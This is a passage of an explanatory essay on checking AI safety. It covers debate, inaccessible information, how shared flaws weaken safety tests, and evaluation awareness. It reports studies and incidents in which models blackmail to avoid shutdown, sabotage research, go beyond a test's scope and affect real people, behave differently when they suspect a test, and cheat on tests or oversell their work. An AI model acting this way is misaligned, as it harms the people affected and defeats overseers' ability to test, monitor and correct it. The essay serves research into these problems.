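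They think the most important next step is to match the results of real debates. If a simulation ranked debate rules in the same order as experiments with language models on questions with known answers, its predictions for larger problems would be more credible.

There is still little evidence from practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production as of October 2026. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might use debate to train an AI research agent not to sabotage its work. The argument requires, among other things, that a model that debates well is also mostly honest, and the paper lists open problems that researchers would have to solve first.

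### Knowledge that small questions don't reach

Christiano helped invent both amplification and debate, but wrote in 2020 that he did not find it very plausible that either could solve the alignment problem alone. He expected models to acquire some knowledge that amplification would never produce, so a model trained on the answers from amplification would never learn to report that knowledge.

Debate may not make a claim checkable if the model's knowledge of it comes from patterns in data rather than step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, and debate is designed for the second. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to give an argument that a layperson could check. A model may have many such intuitions, and its opponent in a debate may share them without being able to defend them either.

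Some questions also never lead to anything the judge can observe. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which two models can't usefully debate if nobody ever reveals the result. The models could debate what Alice is thinking and quote everything she has written, but the judge would still be relying on what she said. If she always speaks well of a manager she dislikes, the quotations would support the wrong answer.

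Even so, both methods could make many more facts accessible. Christiano said amplification addresses some of the most obvious obstacles, such as AI systems' advantage over people in speed and experience. No judge has time to read the haulage company's archive, but a judge who trusts the debate can learn the exact number of late deliveries from a single line. By Christiano's first rule, people can then use that number to check other claims, such as whether the company owes its customers compensation.

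The results would have to be very reliable for people to build on them in this way. If a conclusion depended on ten debates with independent errors, each as accurate as the best digit experiment (88.9%), all ten would be right only 31% of the time.

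## What can be checked about whether an AI system is safe?

People want to rely on AI systems being safe, but this is one of the hardest conclusions to check. Developers can see whether a model behaves well in a test. They most need to know how it will behave when it could do serious harm, and the only direct way to find out is to give it the chance. Because this behaviour is inaccessible, developers have to infer it from the test behaviour they can access.

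Making a test more realistic brings it closer to real use, but can also make it dangerous. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

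### From tests to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In each round, people and the current agents estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). This estimate is called the overall safety assessment. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps to assess its successor.

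The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that a safety assessment could still be badly wrong:

1. Nobody can safely observe whether a powerful model would cause a disaster, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's activations and experiments on weaker models.
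2. Someone has to judge what the proxies reveal about the model's behaviour in other situations, which is a hard-to-supervise task.
3. Training agents on human approval leaves mostly errors that reviewers miss.
4. The assessment combines many studies that share assumptions. If researchers treat these studies as independent, they will be too confident.
5. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Here, the result that exposes the mistake could be the disaster itself.

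Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find than those of human researchers, which can also go undetected. Agents can make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce research faster than people can review it, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. If agents also design the measures that other agents optimise, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

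The argument describes a way to fail but not how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues point to current models that cheat on tests or oversell their work, but they acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. The number of undetected errors is necessarily unknown.

### A true task and its training proxy

Developers could try to train agents to make better judgements about safety. Because people can't grade these judgements reliably, Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on a related task that is easier to train for. They call this a "training proxy" for the "true task", which is the task people want the agent to perform. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

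Researchers can grade these predictions by running the tests. An agent that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models lie, and that knowledge would help it design a good experiment.

But suppose the model under study always tells the truth when a question looks like a test and sometimes lies otherwise. One agent learns that the model is honest, while another learns that it is reliably honest only when a question looks like a test. Both agents predict the results of the existing tests perfectly and get the same reward, but only the second has learned that an experiment must not look like a test if it is to expose the lying. Bowkis and colleagues write that the training proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it.

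Researchers also can't measure whether the transfer worked, because they would have to grade the agent's experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues suggest learning enough about how models generalise to predict which proxies will transfer, or using scalable oversight, such as debate, to grade the true task. But even when a safety assessment is split into parts, people still have to make difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one.

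Some people hope that training on more and more verifiable tasks will eventually produce good judgement on everything else. Models already write well, even though no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so models probably learned to write well from human feedback. If so, their writing gives little reason to expect them to do well on tasks where human feedback is misleading.

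### How much ten passed tests can prove

Combining sound studies can be difficult too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the chance that a model is unsafe is 50% before any testing. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all $n$ of them with probability $2^{-n}$, and Bayes' rule gives

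$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid n \text{ tests passed}) = \frac{2^{-n}}{1 + 2^{-n}}$$

After ten passed tests, the risk is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any model pass all of them. An unsafe model then passes ten tests with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10.1%. The risk after ten passed tests is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%.

| Tests passed | Risk if tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
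|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

If the tests might share a flaw, the second ten reduce the risk very little, and no number of further tests can bring it below 1 in 11. Better tests help more than additional ones. If the chance of a shared flaw were 5%, passing ten tests would leave a risk of 4.8%. If the ten tests came in two groups of five, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the risk would be 1.6%.

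A perfect record is also a reason to trust the tests less. In this example, the probability that the tests share a flaw rises from 10% to 18% after the model passes all ten, because a model is more likely to pass flawed tests than sound ones.

In practice, researchers don't know the chance of a shared flaw. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared interpretability technique. Others are hidden, such as reviewers' biases or training data that all the agents share. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time.

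An assessment based on a few key papers would have fewer hidden connections. But if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice.

### Training on the test and training on advice

Developers also train models to avoid the unsafe behaviour they find, which can make a test less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a test made of three fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The test records whether the model resorts to blackmail. The other two dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

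Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first tried training it on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of these, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Although every example showed the right behaviour, this training lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then produced new responses with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses more often included the AI's ethical reasons, and training on them worked much better.

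In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gave careful advice. For example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. These conversations looked much less like the test, because the AI didn't have to act.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| AI declines the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
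| AI declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with 28 times less text. The data's quality mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote every response in the last step of preparation to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

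Outside the test, training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and the model trained on advice did best overall in an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment. A comparison of released models fits this pattern, though it is weaker evidence because the models also differ in other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had such training.

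Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train directly on cases like those in the test, because developers may lose the ability to detect a problem that the training hasn't solved. In the calculation above, this would be like adding a flaw that lets an unsafe model pass.

Other material unlike the test also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

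These results are encouraging evidence of transfer, but only from training to tests. The broader audits cover more situations than the three dilemmas, but someone still had to think of each situation and be able to simulate it safely. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action in some other scenario.

### When a model suspects a test

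Safety tests may share the flaw that models can recognise them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model may identify a possible test without mentioning it in its output, and then only its internal activity can reveal that it did so.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

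As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of the effect matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 2.9% of evaluations and 18.1% of real tasks.

Evaluation awareness would do no harm if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test. This property is called evaluation invariance, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes it as a goal. But to check for it, researchers need cases in which the model doesn't suspect a test. These cases become rarer as the model suspects tests more often, and those that remain may be unusual in other ways.

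Suspicion can also go along with worse behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulations. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that nobody could get hurt therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

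Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would also behave well to pass the test.

### Checking the assessment from outside

Developers can also monitor models in use and try to stop harmful actions as they happen. Often another AI model reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor that raises no alarm leaves the same doubt as a passed test, because the agent may have done nothing wrong or the monitor may have missed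 a harmful action.

Outside experts can review a company's safety assessment, but how much they can check depends on their access. In October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

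A review like this can show whether a report's conclusion follows from its evidence, but not whether the company ran the right experiments or described them correctly. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced closer access for independent evaluators.

### Why competition makes the gap dangerous

In his 2020 essay, Christiano argued that inaccessible facts become a safety problem when people care about them, ignoring them is a competitive disadvantage, and some AI systems can use them to gain influence. People care about such facts when, for example, they want others to be happy and not just to smile for the camera.

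Christiano illustrated the disadvantage with a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means trying two options and keeping the one that does better on some easily measured number. If the number is weekly sales, the company might choose misleading adverts because they sell more this week, and skip software repairs because they sell nothing. Every test could be right about sales, but Christiano expected such a company to use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, research would stop, and it would struggle to hire people and get into trouble with regulators.

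People would be at a disadvantage if AI could help them only with accessible numbers. To compete, they would need to ask which plan would leave them in a good position next year. The answer depends on how valuable their knowledge is, how loyal their allies are and whether anyone is deceiving them, all of which may be inaccessible.

An AI system with a different goal might not have this difficulty. Training can reward a system for its results over the next 50 minutes, and the system might generalise to pursuing the same kind of results over 50 years. If money and influence would help it reach that goal, the system has a reason to use everything it knows to get them, including facts that its developers can't make it report.

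Christiano argued that people can steer AI towards human flourishing only if a particular quantity is accessible, how well a plan serves that aim, but that AI can be dangerous if any long-term goal that influence would help achieve is accessible.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 possible long-term goals, including human flourishing, and that each has a 5% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one of the 99 goals other than human flourishing is accessible is $1 - 0.95^{99}$, or 99.4%. Like the first calculation about safety tests, this one assumes independence. If whatever makes one long-term goal inaccessible also affects the others, the chance that at least one is accessible could be much lower. An accessible goal isn't dangerous until someone builds a capable system that pursues it, deliberately or by accident, and Christiano left open how likely that is.

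One reader suggested giving AI systems the more modest target of keeping people able to achieve many different goals. Money, knowledge and a good reputation help with most goals, so a system could protect them without knowing exactly what people value. But the reader recognised that people's ability to achieve their goals can't be observed directly either. Christiano agreed that measuring it would be progress, but thought the measure would leave out other important things, such as people's ability to think through what they want without interference.

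Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, found the idea of inaccessible information important but deceptively hard to reason about. Shah often thinks of the aim of alignment as finding what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning still works far beyond what anyone has checked. Shah thinks it reasonably likely that AI reasoning will too. In that case, the main danger is that AI systems will reason well in pursuit of goals that people don't share, and a system's goals are also hard to check.

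A later reviewer of Christiano's essay was more pessimistic about whether safe AI systems could compete with unsafe ones. Debate and amplification use accessible questions, such as what would convince a judge, to learn about inaccessible ones. The reviewer argued that even if this never misled anyone, the indirect approach would make safe systems perform worse. A system with the goal of making paperclips could reason directly about paperclips, while a safe system would have to work out what people would conclude. The reviewer suspected that this trade-off between safety and performance can't be avoided, and hoped for a period in which only safe systems were very powerful, so that people could use them to build defences. This would require control over which systems developers deploy, as well as better training.

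### Can weaker systems provide the feedback?

Developers may not have to get everything right the first time if weaker systems fail in similar ways and people can fix the causes. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagree about the risks of AI, but according to the Alignment Newsletter, both predict that superintelligent AI probably won't cause human extinction. One reason is that they expect people to find and fix problems through extensive testing or after early failures.

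The work on blackmail shows how this can happen. After finding the behaviour in Claude 4 models, Anthropic looked for its cause, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of the training consisted of conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made behaviour in the test improve faster, although the model never needed the tools. Anthropic used what it had learned to train later models, and Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the test. This result was better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's similar score because Anthropic had kept scenarios like the test out of Opus 4.5's training.

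Real failures also provide feedback. Since the July incident, AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

People can learn this way only if they can see a failure and recover from it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that both conditions are often met today. Current models often write down their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways, and the harm they can do is limited. But a more capable model may be better at hiding a failure and could do more damage before anyone finds it. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without endangering anyone, but people may not have that long to correct a mistaken belief that a powerful AI system is safe.

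People may also fail to act on what they learn. Victoria Krakovna compared AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. Despite earlier epidemics such as SARS and clear warnings in February 2020, many countries lost a month in which they could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests. In the newsletter, Shah agreed that the response could have been better, but expected AI to bring fewer entirely new problems and leave more time for decisions.

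Researchers can already study some of this using judgements that are hard to make but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results an agent has not seen, and tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. They also propose an exercise in which one team gets an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show which errors reviewers tend to miss, at least among errors that someone knew how to plant.
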